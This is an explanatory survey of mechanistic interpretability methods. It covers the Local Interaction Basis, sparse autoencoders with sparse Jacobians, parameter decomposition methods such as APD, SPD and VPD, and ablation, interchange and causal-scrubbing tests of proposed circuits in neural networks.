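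The strongest edges in that network formed a path with one feature per layer, and these features separated animals from vehicles. The researchers measured this separation as the chance that a random image from one group scores higher than a random image from the other, which would be 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The feature in the final layer scored 0.932, nearly as high as the full network's 0.946. PCA spread the same distinction over several directions.

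The label "animal" or "vehicle" explained only 54 percent of the variation in this feature. The rest could be noise, or the feature could have a second function that the researchers had missed. To find out, they set the feature to its average value for each image's true group. Accuracy rose from 47.6 to 54.6 percent, whereas it should have fallen if the erased variation had served some other important purpose.

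The correction uses the right answer about the group, so it isn't a way to build a better classifier. The original network put 88.2 percent of images in the right group. If it chose equally well within the group for the remaining images, perfect knowledge of the group would raise its accuracy to about 47.6/0.882, or 54 percent. Correcting one feature gave almost exactly this improvement, which suggests that the network relies on that feature for nearly all of the distinction between groups. The researchers did not report the same test on a PCA direction, so the result is stronger evidence for their interpretation of the feature than for LIB's advantage over PCA.

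### Language models

Bushnaq and colleagues then tried LIB on two language models. GPT-2 small, released by OpenAI in 2019, has 12 layers and a residual stream of 768 numbers. TinyStories-1M, trained on simple children's stories, has 8 layers and a residual stream of 64 numbers.

These models also contain layer normalisation, which divides a layer's activations by a measure of their spread. Every feature affects the spread and is affected by it, so a naive graph would connect everything to everything. To avoid this, the researchers gave the spread its own node.

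The four highest-ranked directions in GPT-2 small are interpretable and track position in the text. The first picks out the opening position, the second grows steadily with position, and the other two rise and fall in waves. Position explains about 97 percent of the variation in these four directions.

Few of the others had a clear meaning. One direction responded most strongly to the beginnings of surnames and brand names, but also to text that didn't fit this pattern. Another responded most strongly to "Hawk" in the name of a graphics card, but this didn't explain the text that activated it moderately. Looking only at the strongest examples would have made such directions seem more interpretable than they were. PCA directions looked much the same.

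The interaction graph was also hard to read. Some of its structure made sense, such as strong edges from position features into attention, which often depends on position. But the other edges across attention and the neurons were too dense to interpret, and the researchers found no evidence of modules.

For the edge test, they allowed the loss to rise by 0.1, a threshold they describe as arbitrary and relatively large. With either basis, they could then remove 80 to 95 percent of the edges in GPT-2 small. LIB did slightly better in some early attention layers and most neuron layers, but the results were noisy. Even removing 95 percent leaves a large graph, because two layers with 768 features each have about 590,000 possible edges, and 5 percent of those is roughly 29,000.

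LIB was consistently sparser than PCA across the attention and neuron layers of TinyStories-1M. This could be because the model is smaller than GPT-2 small or because the researchers used more data. They computed the Jacobians on 10 million tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 512,000 for GPT-2 small. They did not repeat the GPT-2 experiment with more data. They argue that even if more data raised the share of removable edges from about 80 to 90 percent, it would not allow a qualitatively different kind of analysis.

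### Why did it fail?

The researchers blame the assumption that a layer has no more features than dimensions, which leaves no room for superposition. They left superposition out on purpose, to test the simplest version of the theory first and to try something different from the many researchers who were already assuming it.

This diagnosis fits the results, since addition modulo 113 requires only a few waves and the image classifiers sort pictures into only ten classes, so neither task needs many features. But the experiments did not isolate superposition from the other differences between small networks and language models. LIB also assumes that one set of coordinates suits every input and that derivatives capture how features interact, and either assumption could fail in a language model.

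A commenter on Apollo Research's announcement suggested that the Jacobian can miss an important connection when attention puts nearly all its weight on one position, because small changes then have almost no effect on the attention. The reply was that evaluating gradients along a path from a baseline, instead of at a single point, gave similar results. This makes the commenter's explanation less likely, though it doesn't directly test the assumption that one basis suits every input.

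The choice of PCA as a baseline also limits the comparison, because beating PCA doesn't show that LIB was the best method available, even before considering the tests on language models. PCA was a natural minimum, since LIB is an attempt to improve on it. But Bushnaq and colleagues say that sparse autoencoders gave features that seemed easier to interpret than LIB's. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a long list of directions, usually many more than the layer has dimensions, and approximates each set of activations using only a few of them.

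The paper doesn't compare LIB with two useful baselines. Researchers already know that the addition networks compute with waves, so a better baseline for those networks would be the number of edges needed in a hand-chosen Fourier basis. A second baseline, whitening the activations and then applying a random rotation, would isolate the contribution of the Jacobian step.

LIB describes the activations exactly, apart from the directions it drops, whereas a sparse autoencoder only approximates them. Bushnaq, in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimates that replacing a language model's activations with this approximation usually makes the model perform like one trained with less than a tenth of the computation. A sparse autoencoder's description can therefore be easier to read partly because it leaves out some of what the network does.

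### Sparse connections between more features

Bushnaq and colleagues released their code as *rib (LIB)*, where "rib" comes from the method's earlier name. They hoped to extend LIB to cases with more features than dimensions. Other researchers have since combined sparse autoencoders with sparse interactions, apparently without building directly on LIB.

Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, train one autoencoder on the inputs to a layer of neurons and another on its outputs. LIB calculates its coordinates from the Jacobians, but this method learns its features while penalising large entries in the Jacobian between them:

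loss = input error + output error + (λ/k²) × sum of |J_ij|

k is the number of features active at once in each autoencoder, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With about 32,000 features on each side, the full Jacobian has about a billion entries for each token. At most k² of them can be nonzero (1,024 when k is 32), which makes the calculation manageable.

On Pythia, a family of open language models, the penalty made the Jacobians much sparser with only a small loss of accuracy in the reconstructed activations. Farnik and colleagues also repeated the procedure on a model with random weights, a control that the LIB experiments lacked. They found much less sparsity, which suggests that the method detects structure learned in training. To check the use of derivatives, they lowered active input features by 1, a large change given a typical value of 2.5. For 97.7 percent of feature pairs,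 the Jacobian closely predicted the size of the change in the output feature. However, the method handles only one layer of neurons at a time and doesn't cover attention.

In *SCALAR*, Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues (2025) measure the strength of edges between autoencoder features much as LIB does, using the root mean square of integrated gradients. They then remove edges in order of strength and record how much the model's predictions change. Stefan Heimersheim worked on both SCALAR and the LIB paper.

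They used this test to evaluate "staircase" autoencoders, in which later layers can reuse features from earlier ones. On GPT-2 small, these scored 38.7 percent better than standard autoencoders after dividing by the number of possible edges. This adjustment matters because staircase autoencoders have more features and so more possible edges. In a smaller model, their scores across whole transformer blocks were 63 percent better with the adjustment and 29 percent worse without it.

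Neither approach made individual features easier to understand. Farnik and colleagues' features had about the same automated interpretability scores as standard ones. In Fillingham and colleagues' blind comparison of 1,000 features of each kind, human judges preferred the standard features 348 times and the staircase features 342 times, and had no preference 310 times. Similarly, LIB made interactions in the addition networks sparser but did not produce purer frequencies. Sparse connections may still make a circuit easier to follow, but they do not guarantee that people can interpret its nodes.

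### One basis for every input

*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model with sparse autoencoders* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues, 2026) shows what can go wrong when a method averages Jacobians over many inputs. The researchers studied a transformer that analyses signals from IceCube, a neutrino detector in the Antarctic ice. The transformer's final layer summarises each event in 256 numbers, and a separate output network uses these to estimate the direction the particle came from. The researchers combined the output network's Jacobians over many events to find the directions it responds to most. This is close to LIB's second step, though they do not present it that way.

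One axis accounted for 98 percent of the combined sensitivity. Its cosines with the first two principal components were 0.62 and 0.52, so about a third of its squared length lay outside the plane they span. As in LIB, the Jacobians provided information that PCA on the activations did not.

For the median event, though, this axis captured 0 percent of the output network's sensitivity, and the average across events was 14.9 percent. Most events had Jacobians close to zero, so a minority with large ones determined the result. A second output network was trained to predict the error in the direction estimate, and its main axis captured 77 percent of its sensitivity for the median event. An averaged basis can therefore describe one computation well and another badly, even when both use the same activations.

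Bushnaq later raised a more basic objection to looking for one basis. Suppose a language model represents 1,000 animals in a space of 50 dimensions, where each dimension is an attribute such as size or furriness. Some circuits use the elephant direction to look up facts about elephants, while others respond to size, for animals and houses alike. A circuit that uses size needs up to 1,000 small connections if the graph has a node for each animal, and a circuit that uses elephants needs 50 if the graph has a node for each attribute instead.

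Including both sets of directions doesn't solve the problem, because the animal directions and the attribute directions each already describe the full activation. Splitting the activation between them would give every circuit connections to both. On this view, even a basis with room for superposition could make simple circuits look tangled. One commenter objected that the attributes are the real features and the animals are just combinations of them. Bushnaq replied that some circuits respond to those combinations, and that a graph drawn only in terms of attributes would make those circuits hard to recognise.

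*Activation space interpretability may be doomed* makes a related case for using information about a network's computation as well as its activations. It describes methods that combine PCA on activations and gradients, as LIB does, as steps in this direction, but expresses doubt that existing techniques are sufficient.

Bushnaq suggests first splitting the weights, or the steps between layers, into simple circuits, and then finding which directions each circuit reads and writes. Different circuits could then use different directions in the same layer. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq and colleagues return to interaction graphs, this time using parts of the weights of a 67-million-parameter language model as the nodes.

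## Can the weights themselves be split into circuits?

Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights into parts that can each read from and write to their own directions, whereas the Local Interaction Basis requires all of a layer's circuits to share one set of directions.

In January 2025, Braun and colleagues proposed splitting a network's weights into parts that add up to the original weights (parameter faithfulness). In their proposal, the network should need only a few parts for any input, and each part should be simple, meaning it involves few of the network's matrices and has low rank in each.

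Trivial ways of splitting the weights each fail at least one requirement. Treating the whole network as one part gives a part that adds up exactly to the original weights and is the only one needed for any input, but it explains nothing. Individual weights are very simple parts, but the network needs thousands of them at once.

### More parts than dimensions

The simplest part is a rank-one matrix, which measures how far its input points along one direction and writes that amount along another. A 2 × 3 matrix has a rank of at most two, but it can still be the sum of three useful rank-one parts:

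[1 0 −1; 0 1 −1] = [1 0 0; 0 0 0] + [0 0 0; 0 1 0] + [0 0 −1; 0 0 −1]

This matrix stores three inputs in two dimensions, a small case of superposition. If only one input is active, only the part with that input's column affects the output, because the other two parts multiply zeros.

Singular value decomposition splits the same matrix into two parts:

[½ ½ −1; ½ ½ −1] + [½ −½ 0; −½ ½ 0]

There are fewer of them, but the first and second inputs each need both.

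Reading the inputs back out is harder because the stored directions overlap. Suppose the next layer multiplies by the transposed matrix and applies a ReLU. The first input is stored as (1, 0), and the row (−1, −1) turns this into −1 at the third output, which the ReLU changes to 0. Removing that row gives 0 before the ReLU, and halving it gives −0.5, so the third output is 0 in every case. The same thing happens in the network that stores five features as a pentagon. *Making sense of parameter space decomposition* (2025) explains that this network's second matrix splits into five parts only because the ReLU removes the interference between them.

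### Ranking parts by attribution

Braun and colleagues called their method Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD). It starts with a set of random parts, each as large as the whole network, and trains them by repeating four steps:

1. Run the original network on a batch of inputs and calculate how its outputs would respond to a small change in each weight.
2. Use these derivatives to estimate how much each part contributes to the outputs.
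3. Keep a fixed number of parts with the highest estimates, add them up and run the network with only those weights.
4. Adjust the parts to bring the outputs closer to the original ones.

Training also penalises any difference between the sum of all the parts and the original weights. A third penalty favours simple parts by adding up λ^p over the singular values λ of each active part, with p between 0 and 1. With p = ½, the penalty is 2 for a matrix with singular values 1 and 1, but about 1.4 for one with singular values 2 and 0, so it favours low-rank parts.

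That penalty also makes every singular value smaller, which probably explains why APD's parts came out somewhat too weak. A bigger problem was that APD found the right parts only when the number of parts to keep was set close to the number actually in use, which nobody would know in advance for a real network. The method also needs a lot of memory. For a network with 67 million weights, 10,000 parts of this kind would mean storing 670 billion numbers.

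Derivatives can also miss parts that matter. If two parts contribute 2 and −3 to a ReLU neuron's input, the input is −1 and the output is zero. Small changes to either part leave the output at zero, so both get an attribution of zero. But removing the second part would raise the output to 2.

### Splitting gradients instead of weights

*Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey, April 2025) takes a different approach, called L3D. For each input, L3D uses the network's output on another, randomly chosen input as a reference. It calculates the gradient of the difference between the two outputs, which shows how changing each weight would move the first output towards or away from the reference. L3D learns a set of directions in weight space such that combining a few of them in the right amounts approximately reproduces each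 gradient.

On the pentagon network, L3D found directions almost parallel to the correct ones, but its reconstructed gradients had a relative error of 19 percent, which Chrisman and colleagues attribute to interference. On a network that computes linear combinations of ten inputs through five hidden units, the error was 6.4 percent, and the coefficients read off the directions matched the true ones fairly closely (r² = 0.92). The error rose to 32 percent on a network with four hidden layers that squares each of its five inputs. Much of this error probably came from a setting that kept a tenth of the directions, which, with five directions, meant an average of half a direction per input vector.

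Chrisman and colleagues also moved the weights a short way along one direction at a time. Each move changed the outputs that the direction was supposed to control and barely affected the others, even in the squaring network. Larger moves began to affect the other outputs.

L3D doesn't require parameter faithfulness, because its directions describe useful changes to the weights and don't have to add up to the weights. Like APD, it relies on derivatives. Chrisman and colleagues suspect that derivatives work well because large networks have much more capacity than they need, and that a more efficient training method could change this.

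### Removing parts at random

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, published in June 2025 by three of APD's developers, returns to splitting the weights but tests the parts by removing them instead of using attribution. The method, SPD, divides each matrix into rank-one parts. For a matrix of 768 by 3,072 weights, a rank-one part takes 3,840 numbers to store, while a full-size part would take 2.4 million.

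A small network attached to each part predicts its causal importance, g, on the current input. The prediction ranges from 0, if the part can go, to 1, if it must stay. SPD then multiplies the part by

m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A part with importance 1 stays fully on, while one with importance 0 can be anywhere between off and fully on. SPD penalises any change in the network's output under these random settings. It also penalises importance, because otherwise the small networks could predict 1 for every part.

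Switching unneeded parts fully off would be simpler, but it would allow misleading decompositions that use too few parts for some inputs. *Making sense of parameter space decomposition* illustrates this with the 2 × 2 identity matrix, which passes its input through unchanged. Suppose its inputs lie along four directions, 45 degrees apart. A sound decomposition has one part for each dimension, and diagonal inputs need both. A misleading one has four parts, each copying one of the four directions, and always gets the right output by switching on only the part that matches the input. The four parts add up to twice the identity matrix, but the decomposition can correct the sum with filler parts that add up to minus the identity and never switch on.

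Random removal rules this out. For the input (1, 0), also leaving the 45-degree part on gives (1.5, 0.5), and leaving the filler on gives (0, 0). The genuine decomposition avoids this problem because the parts marked as unneeded contribute nothing at any setting.

### Networks with known parts

Researchers test these methods on toy networks whose mechanisms they think they know. The standard example compresses a list of features into fewer dimensions and then reconstructs it. The correct parts are the columns of its first matrix, and the table compares the recovered columns with these. "Direction" is the average cosine of the angle between recovered and true columns, and "length" is the average ratio of their lengths, so a perfect match scores 1 on both.

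| Network | APD | SPD |
|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | direction 0.998, length 0.893 | direction 1.000, length 0.993 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | direction 0.996, length 0.935 | direction 1.000, length 1.010 |
| 5 in 2, with an identity matrix | not recovered | direction 1.000, length 0.992 |
| 40 in 10, with an identity matrix | not recovered | direction 1.000, length 1.031 |

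The last two networks have an extra identity matrix in the middle. In the smaller one, SPD found five parts for the first matrix and two for the identity. It could use up to 20 parts for each matrix but shrank the rest to almost nothing. The two identity parts were active on nearly every input, which indicates that they belong together.

A harder test uses a network with 50 ReLU neurons that learns to output x + ReLU(x) for each of 100 inputs, only a few of which are active at a time. APD and SPD both split the neurons' input weights into 100 parts, one per input, with each part spread over several neurons. Braun and colleagues checked APD's parts by removing half of them. The output barely changed if the parts for the active inputs were kept, but removing those parts changed it a lot. Some parts also contributed slightly to the output for another input.

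The two methods give different results for the weights out of the neurons. APD again found roughly one part per input, and the researchers took these for the true mechanisms. SPD found 50 parts that switch on together, so they are effectively a single mechanism of rank 50. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* concludes that the earlier answer was wrong and attributes the error to a poor choice of how many parts to keep. The supposedly known answer was therefore partly a guess. The pentagon network is a cleaner test because anyone can read its parts directly from the matrix.

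Both methods can also find mechanisms that span layers. When the researchers spread the 50 neurons over two layers, APD still worked but produced more parts that handled two inputs. SPD worked on the two-layer network and on a three-layer network with 51 neurons and 102 inputs, which APD could not decompose. SPD's results on these deeper networks depended on the random starting point.

### What does the 100-function network compute?

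Braun and colleagues chose this network because it seems to compute 100 nonlinear functions with only 50 neurons. In computation in superposition, a network can compute more functions than it has neurons because few inputs are active at once. Braun and colleagues weren't sure this network was doing the same thing, so they called what it does "compressed computation".

*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat, Molas Medina et al., 2025) argues that the network probably isn't computing in superposition. The network gives its 100 inputs fixed random directions in a 1,000-dimensional space. These directions typically overlap by about 3 percent, so each input leaks slightly into the outputs for the others. Training the neurons to produce clean outputs therefore also trains them to cancel the leakage. When Bhagat and colleagues separated computing the functions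 from cancelling the leakage, the network's advantage over one that handles just 50 of the functions grew with the amount of leakage and vanished without it.

If they are right, the network is a poor test of whether parameter decomposition can take apart computation in superposition. SPD's parts for the incoming weights still closely match the weights the network uses for each input, whatever the neurons do with them. Stefan Heimersheim worked on both APD and the critique, so the doubts come partly from the team that proposed the test. Training the same design with a different loss may produce genuine computation in superposition.

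Another objection is that SPD leaves the matrix of outgoing weights in one piece, even though the interesting question about this network is how 50 neurons serve 100 outputs through that matrix. The defence is that the network applies the matrix in the same way to every input, as it does the identity matrix in the earlier example, so splitting it by input would add structure that the network doesn't have.

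### A two-step circuit in a transformer

In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (November 2025), Christensen and Smith applied SPD to attention. They trained a transformer with two layers, one attention head in each and no neurons. Its input is a row of random symbols in which a special marker appears twice, once at a random place and once at the end. The network has to output the symbol that followed the first marker. If the marker is #, the answer for "k # q d #" is q.

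The expected solution has two steps. In the first layer, q attends to the marker before it and picks up the information that it follows a marker. In the second layer, the final marker attends to the symbol that carries this information and copies that symbol.

SPD recovered this circuit with few parts. It found one part in each of the first layer's query, key and value matrices, which determine where attention goes and what it copies. In the second layer it found one query part, one key part and 11 value parts, about five of which were active at a time. Christensen and Smith think the value matrix needs more parts because it has to distinguish 128 possible symbols. The parts were active mainly at the positions that the two-step solution predicts, although the first layer's key part was sometimes active elsewhere.

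The decomposed network's outputs matched the original's almost exactly, but its first-layer attention did not. Christensen and Smith measured the difference in attention with KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. It was 0.385 in the first layer and 0.002 in the second.

They had to change how SPD predicts importance, because the original version looks at one position at a time, and the same word can matter in one position but not in another. They also tried the method on GPT-2 small with just two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant playing basketball and one about Tiger Woods playing golf. With so little data, most of the model goes unused, and the decomposition can build a new circuit from the unused parts instead of finding the original one. To prevent this, they tested a random subset of the layers at a time. Suppressing one or two of the resulting parts made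 the model much less likely to name the right sport for one athlete and had little effect on the other.

### Removing the worst combination

Random removal can miss rare but damaging combinations of parts. Suppose 1,000 unneeded parts each shift an output by 1, half up and half down. The total shift is zero if the parts are all on or all off. If each part is on by a random amount, the total shift is typically only about 9. But switching off only the downward parts shifts the output by 500.

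In April 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues added a search for such combinations to SPD and called the result adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD). VPD adjusts the settings of the unneeded parts step by step to make the output error as large as possible, then trains the parts to keep the error low under those settings. It also keeps SPD's random removal. If two parts cancel each other, so that removing both is harmless but removing only one isn't, VPD should mark both as needed.

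Researchers want the parts that aren't needed for an input to be harmless in every combination, whether switched on or off, so that explanations of single inputs can be combined. Switching all the unneeded parts off together is too weak a test, because a lookup table can pass it. Such a decomposition has a separate part for every training input, built to give the right output on that input, and a filler part that makes the parts add up to the network's weights. It reveals nothing about how the network works, and it gives wrong outputs when some of the unneeded parts stay on. If a decomposition meets the stricter requirement, researchers can put together the parts needed for two inputs and the result will still work for both.

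Full robustness may be too strict a requirement, though. The 1,000 small shifts could be interference from circuits that have no real role on the current input, and a strict enough search would mark all of those circuits as needed. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a theoretical case where this happens, and they haven't settled on how strict the search should be. They suggest asking which removals researchers would realistically want to make.

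VPD also changes the penalty on importance. Several circuits that are never active together can sometimes add up to a single rank-one part, and SPD's penalty doesn't favour separating them. It is 200 for one part needed on 200 inputs, and also 200 in total for two parts needed on 100 inputs each. VPD adds a penalty that multiplies each part's total by log₂(1 + total). This added penalty is about 1,530 for the single part and about 1,330 for the two separate parts together, so training favours the split.

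### A language model with 67 million weights

Bushnaq and colleagues used VPD on a four-layer language model, leaving out the embedding and unembedding. About 10,000 parts stayed in use, out of 38,912 available, and the model needed an average of 205 at each position in a text. They measured how well the parts reproduced the model's predictions, and expressed each loss as the share of its training that the original model had needed to reach the same loss:

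| Weights used | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts fully on | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unneeded parts at random settings | 2.84 | 27% |
| Unneeded parts fully off | 2.94 | 12% |

The 205 parts alone therefore perform like a model that has had about an eighth of the training. Removing certain combinations of the supposedly unneeded parts does far more damage. When an adversarial search chose the combination, the KL divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of search and 25 after 160 steps.

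For comparison, the researchers trained transcoders, which imitate a layer of neurons using a much wider layer with few active units. VPD lost less accuracy for the same number of active units when each method used its usual training objective. With matched objectives, VPD had no clear advantage, although its results depended less on the choice of objective.

VPD was less prone than transcoders to feature splitting, in which a method with more parts available divides broad features into narrower ones. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available parts from half to four times the original, VPD kept using between 6,500 and 7,000 of them (with a different threshold for "in use" than before), while transcoders used nearly all of theirs. VPD resists splitting because a narrow part would disturb the output whenever it stayed on for an input it wasn't meant for.

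Many parts in the attention layers spread over several heads. For example, the most active query and key parts in the second layer together direct attention to recent words, and removing their interaction destroys this behaviour in every head that shows it strongly. The researchers also traced how the model predicts a closing angle bracket. Fourteen parts were enough to predict it correctly with all the others turned off, but they failed completely under adversarial removal. Only a much larger graph withstood that test.

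Bushnaq and colleagues then edited the model by hand. One part in the third layer switches on at the first character of emoticons such as ":)". They changed the direction this part writes to, so that the model completes emoticons with an "o", as in a surprised face. For comparison, they fine-tuned a small add-on to do the same. With 10 training examples, the add-on disturbed nearby text less than the hand edit but did worse on text in general. With 947 examples, it did better on both. They call the emoticon edit cherry-picked because they chose a task for which they had already found dedicated parts.

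### Are the parts circuits?

SPD and VPD return rank-one parts, each within a single matrix, but a circuit usually runs through several matrices. In the toy networks, researchers could group the parts by hand because they knew what to expect. VPD includes an automatic method for grouping parts that tend to be necessary at the same time, but Bushnaq and colleagues did not tune it carefully and rarely used it, since they found most parts interpretable on their own.

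The grouping method compares parts only at the same position in a text. In Christensen and Smith's two-step circuit, the second layer's query part works at the final marker and its key part works at the symbol to copy. The method would therefore have no basis for grouping them, even though neither is useful alone.

The results also still depend on settings. If SPD's penalty on importance is too weak, several parts switch on for a single input. If it is too strong, the method splits one large mechanism into many parts, whose importances are well below 1 even where those parts are needed. Bushnaq and colleagues consider the results much less sensitive to this penalty than to APD's fixed number of parts. But VPD has five penalties to balance, and a language model has no known correct decomposition to check the balance against.

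It isn't clear that such parts exist in real networks. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that calling VPD's parts the true mechanisms assumes that networks outside toy examples have mechanisms in this sense. The stable number of parts is evidence that they do, because an arbitrary decomposition would probably have used more parts when given room for them. The collapse under adversarial removal is evidence that these particular parts, at least, are not the true mechanisms. Better training might fix this, or the model might not divide cleanly.

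### Modular addition

None of the papers on these methods reports a result for modular addition or any other grokked task, and nobody else appears to have published one. The experiment would take little compute, and researchers could compare the results with the detailed account they already have of the network.

It would also be a difficult test, because all these methods assume that each input needs only some of the network's mechanisms, and the addition network uses all five key frequencies on every sum. *making sense of parameter space decomposition* lists two relevant open questions: what happens to mechanisms that every input needs, and what happens when several modules do the same job in parallel and the network combines their results. SPD's treatment of the identity matrix suggests that it would probably find the ten wave directions in the weights from the neurons to the logits but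 have no basis for grouping them by frequency, since they would all be active together.

The embedding could be even less informative. Each number has its own column, which the network uses only when that number appears in the sum. Splitting the embedding into 113 columns would satisfy all three requirements, and each sum would need only two parts. Describing it as waves would take about ten parts for every sum. A method designed to keep the number of active parts low would produce the columns, and no single column would show the waves that Nanda and colleagues found.

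## How is a proposed circuit tested by intervention?

If a proposed circuit is correct, changing one of its components should change the network's answers in the way the explanation predicts, and changing anything else should have no effect. Nanda and colleagues tested the modular-addition circuit this way by deleting waves, and VPD searches for the most damaging combination of parts to remove. Stricter tests of this kind check more of the explanation.

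An imaginary network adds two-digit numbers using three components. T adds the tens digits, U computes the answer's last digit, and K outputs 1 if there is a ten to carry and 0 if not. The network's answer is 10(T + K) + U. For 17 + 25, T is 3, K is 1 and U is 2, which gives 42.

### Replacing one activation

Zero ablation sets K to 0. The network then answers 32 for 17 + 25 but still gets 30 + 47 right, which fits the idea that K handles carrying. But zero isn't always a neutral value. If K were 5 for "no carry" and 6 for "carry", and the network subtracted 5 later, setting K to 0 would make every sum wrong, and K would seem essential even for sums with no carry.

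Mean ablation sets K to its average over all sums, which is 0.45 because 45 of the 100 possible pairs of last digits add up to ten or more. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, point out that mean ablation deletes the information that varies between inputs but keeps whatever is constant, such as the offset of 5. However, no real sum has a carry of 0.45, and later components may respond to that value in unusual ways.

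Resampling takes K's value from another, randomly chosen sum, so K always has a value that occurs in real sums. The answer is off by ten about half the time and correct otherwise, because the two sums often have the same carry. The combination of values can still be impossible. For example, U can't be 9 when there is a carry, because two digits add up to at most 18.

If ablating a component leaves the network's answers unchanged, the network can do without that component on those inputs while everything else is intact. If the answers change, the component matters, but the change doesn't show what the component computes.

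### Keeping the circuit or removing it

To test a whole circuit, researchers can ablate everything outside it and see whether the network still works, or ablate the circuit and see whether the network fails. Suppose the imaginary network has a fourth component, J, which also computes the carry, and the network uses the larger of K's and J's outputs. With J set to zero, the network still gets every sum right, so T, U and K are enough, but this doesn't show that the network normally relies on K.

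Removing T, U and K together ruins the answers, so the rest of the network doesn't contain a complete backup. But removing any larger set that contains them also ruins the answers, and the whole network trivially passes both tests. Researchers therefore also want the circuit to be small.

Miller and colleagues describe another way to test whether a circuit is enough to produce the network's behavior. Researchers run the network on an altered input and restore only the circuit's activations to their values on the original input. This is a weaker test than ablating everything outside the circuit, because the restored signals can reach the output through connections that aren't part of the proposed circuit. Researchers can also replace a component's output either everywhere or only on its connection to one later component. If the explanation names specific connections, only the second method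 tests it.

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* turns these ideas into statistical tests of whether a circuit preserves the behaviour, whether the behaviour is confined to it and whether it has any unnecessary parts. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites that work as evidence that many published circuits fail strict tests.

### Swapping activations between inputs

Unlike these tests, an interchange intervention checks whether K represents a carry. It moves an activation from one input to another. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, gives the example of running a network on 30 + 47, recording the part that supposedly holds the carry, and inserting it while the network works on 17 + 25. Since 30 + 47 has no carry, the answer should change from 42 to 32 if the explanation is right. That specific wrong answer is much better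 evidence than a general loss of accuracy, because few other explanations predict it.

Causal abstraction is the theory behind this test. Researchers write their explanation as a small program and match each of its variables to a part of the network. They then run both on one input, replace the values of a variable and its matching part with those from a second input, and compare the outputs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these swaps for which the outputs agree.

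The choice of inputs strongly affects this score. With randomly chosen sums, a component that did nothing would score about 50 percent when tested as the carry, because half of the swaps shouldn't change the answer. Mueller and colleagues therefore choose pairs of inputs for which swapping different variables should give different answers. They also leave out inputs that the model gets wrong, so their scores don't show whether an explanation accounts for the model's mistakes.

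A high score on well-chosen pairs rules out the possibility that K is needed for some reason unrelated to carrying, but it does not show how the network computes K or whether another component holds a second copy.

Researchers also have to guess which variables to look for and where, as Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* acknowledges. Distributed alignment search removes part of the guesswork by training a set of directions to pass the interchange test for a chosen variable. Makelov and colleagues objected that this can produce an illusion, in which the swap changes the output through a normally dormant pathway. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) argues that this definition of an illusion also rejects intuitive, desirable explanations, and attributes the reported cases to how Makelov and colleagues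 trained and evaluated the directions.

### Resampling everything that shouldn't matter

An interchange intervention usually changes one variable and leaves the rest of the network alone. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* describes a stricter test that replaces every activation with one that should be equivalent if the explanation is right.

In the imaginary network, K should depend only on whether the last digits add up to at least ten. When the network computes 17 + 25, K's value can therefore be taken from 38 + 46. T's value can come from 24 + 13, whose tens digits also add up to 3, and U's from 51 + 61, whose last digits add up to 2. The value of any component that the explanation leaves out can come from any sum. With all these replacements, the network should still answer 42.

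Suppose K actually handles the carry only when the tens digits add up to less than ten, and another component handles the rest. K would pass the earlier tests on sums below 100. But scrubbing might replace K's value with its value on 58 + 76, which is 0, and the answer would then usually come out as 32.

If the network still performs well after scrubbing, the details that the explanation ignores matter little for the inputs tested, at least on average. A wrong explanation can still pass if errors cancel out. A vague explanation can also pass, because it allows few replacements. For example, the explanation "the network somehow adds the numbers" only allows swapping 17 + 25 for other sums that make 42, so an accurate network is certain to pass.

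Full scrubbing also takes a lot of computation because it treats each path from input to output separately, and Miller and colleagues note that the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. Redwood Research applied the method to a small language model that continues repeated sequences and to a network that classifies sequences of parentheses.

### How much the choice of ablation matters

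The imaginary circuit of T, U and K gets every sum right if J is set to zero. If J is resampled instead, about a quarter of the answers are wrong, because J sometimes signals a carry when K correctly doesn't.

Miller and colleagues found much larger differences in a real case, the best-known circuit in GPT-2 small. It completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with the right name. The researchers who discovered it measured how much higher the model scores "Mary" than "John", and reported that the circuit alone kept 87 percent of this gap. Miller and colleagues varied the test by replacing connections instead of whole components, resampling instead of averaging, and ablating at every word instead of only at the ones the circuit specifies. The results ranged from below zero to above 100 percent. The version closest to the original hypothesis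 had a median well over 100 percent, meaning that the gap was larger in the circuit than in the full model.

Averaging the preferences over all sentences before computing the percentage gave lower scores than computing a percentage for each sentence and averaging those. Some individual sentences scored tens of thousands of percent, so a good average can hide large errors in both directions.

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether such scores can at least be used to pick the better of two circuits of the same size. They ran four circuit-finding methods on four language-model tasks and compared the resulting circuits in pairs on two measures: how closely a circuit's output probabilities matched the full model's, and how often it gave the same answer as the model on new prompts (or, for one task, a correct answer). With resampling, the circuit that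 did better on the first measure did worse on the second in 13 to 24 percent of pairs, depending on the method. Over all four methods, the rate was 18 percent with resampling, 28 percent with mean ablation and 41 percent with zero ablation.

The comparison is biased towards resampling, because Geng and colleagues always used resampling to decide which circuit was better. Many of the reversals were also small. When the researchers made circuits by editing known ones, the wrong choice was a median of 1 percentage point worse with resampling, but 14 points worse with zero ablation.

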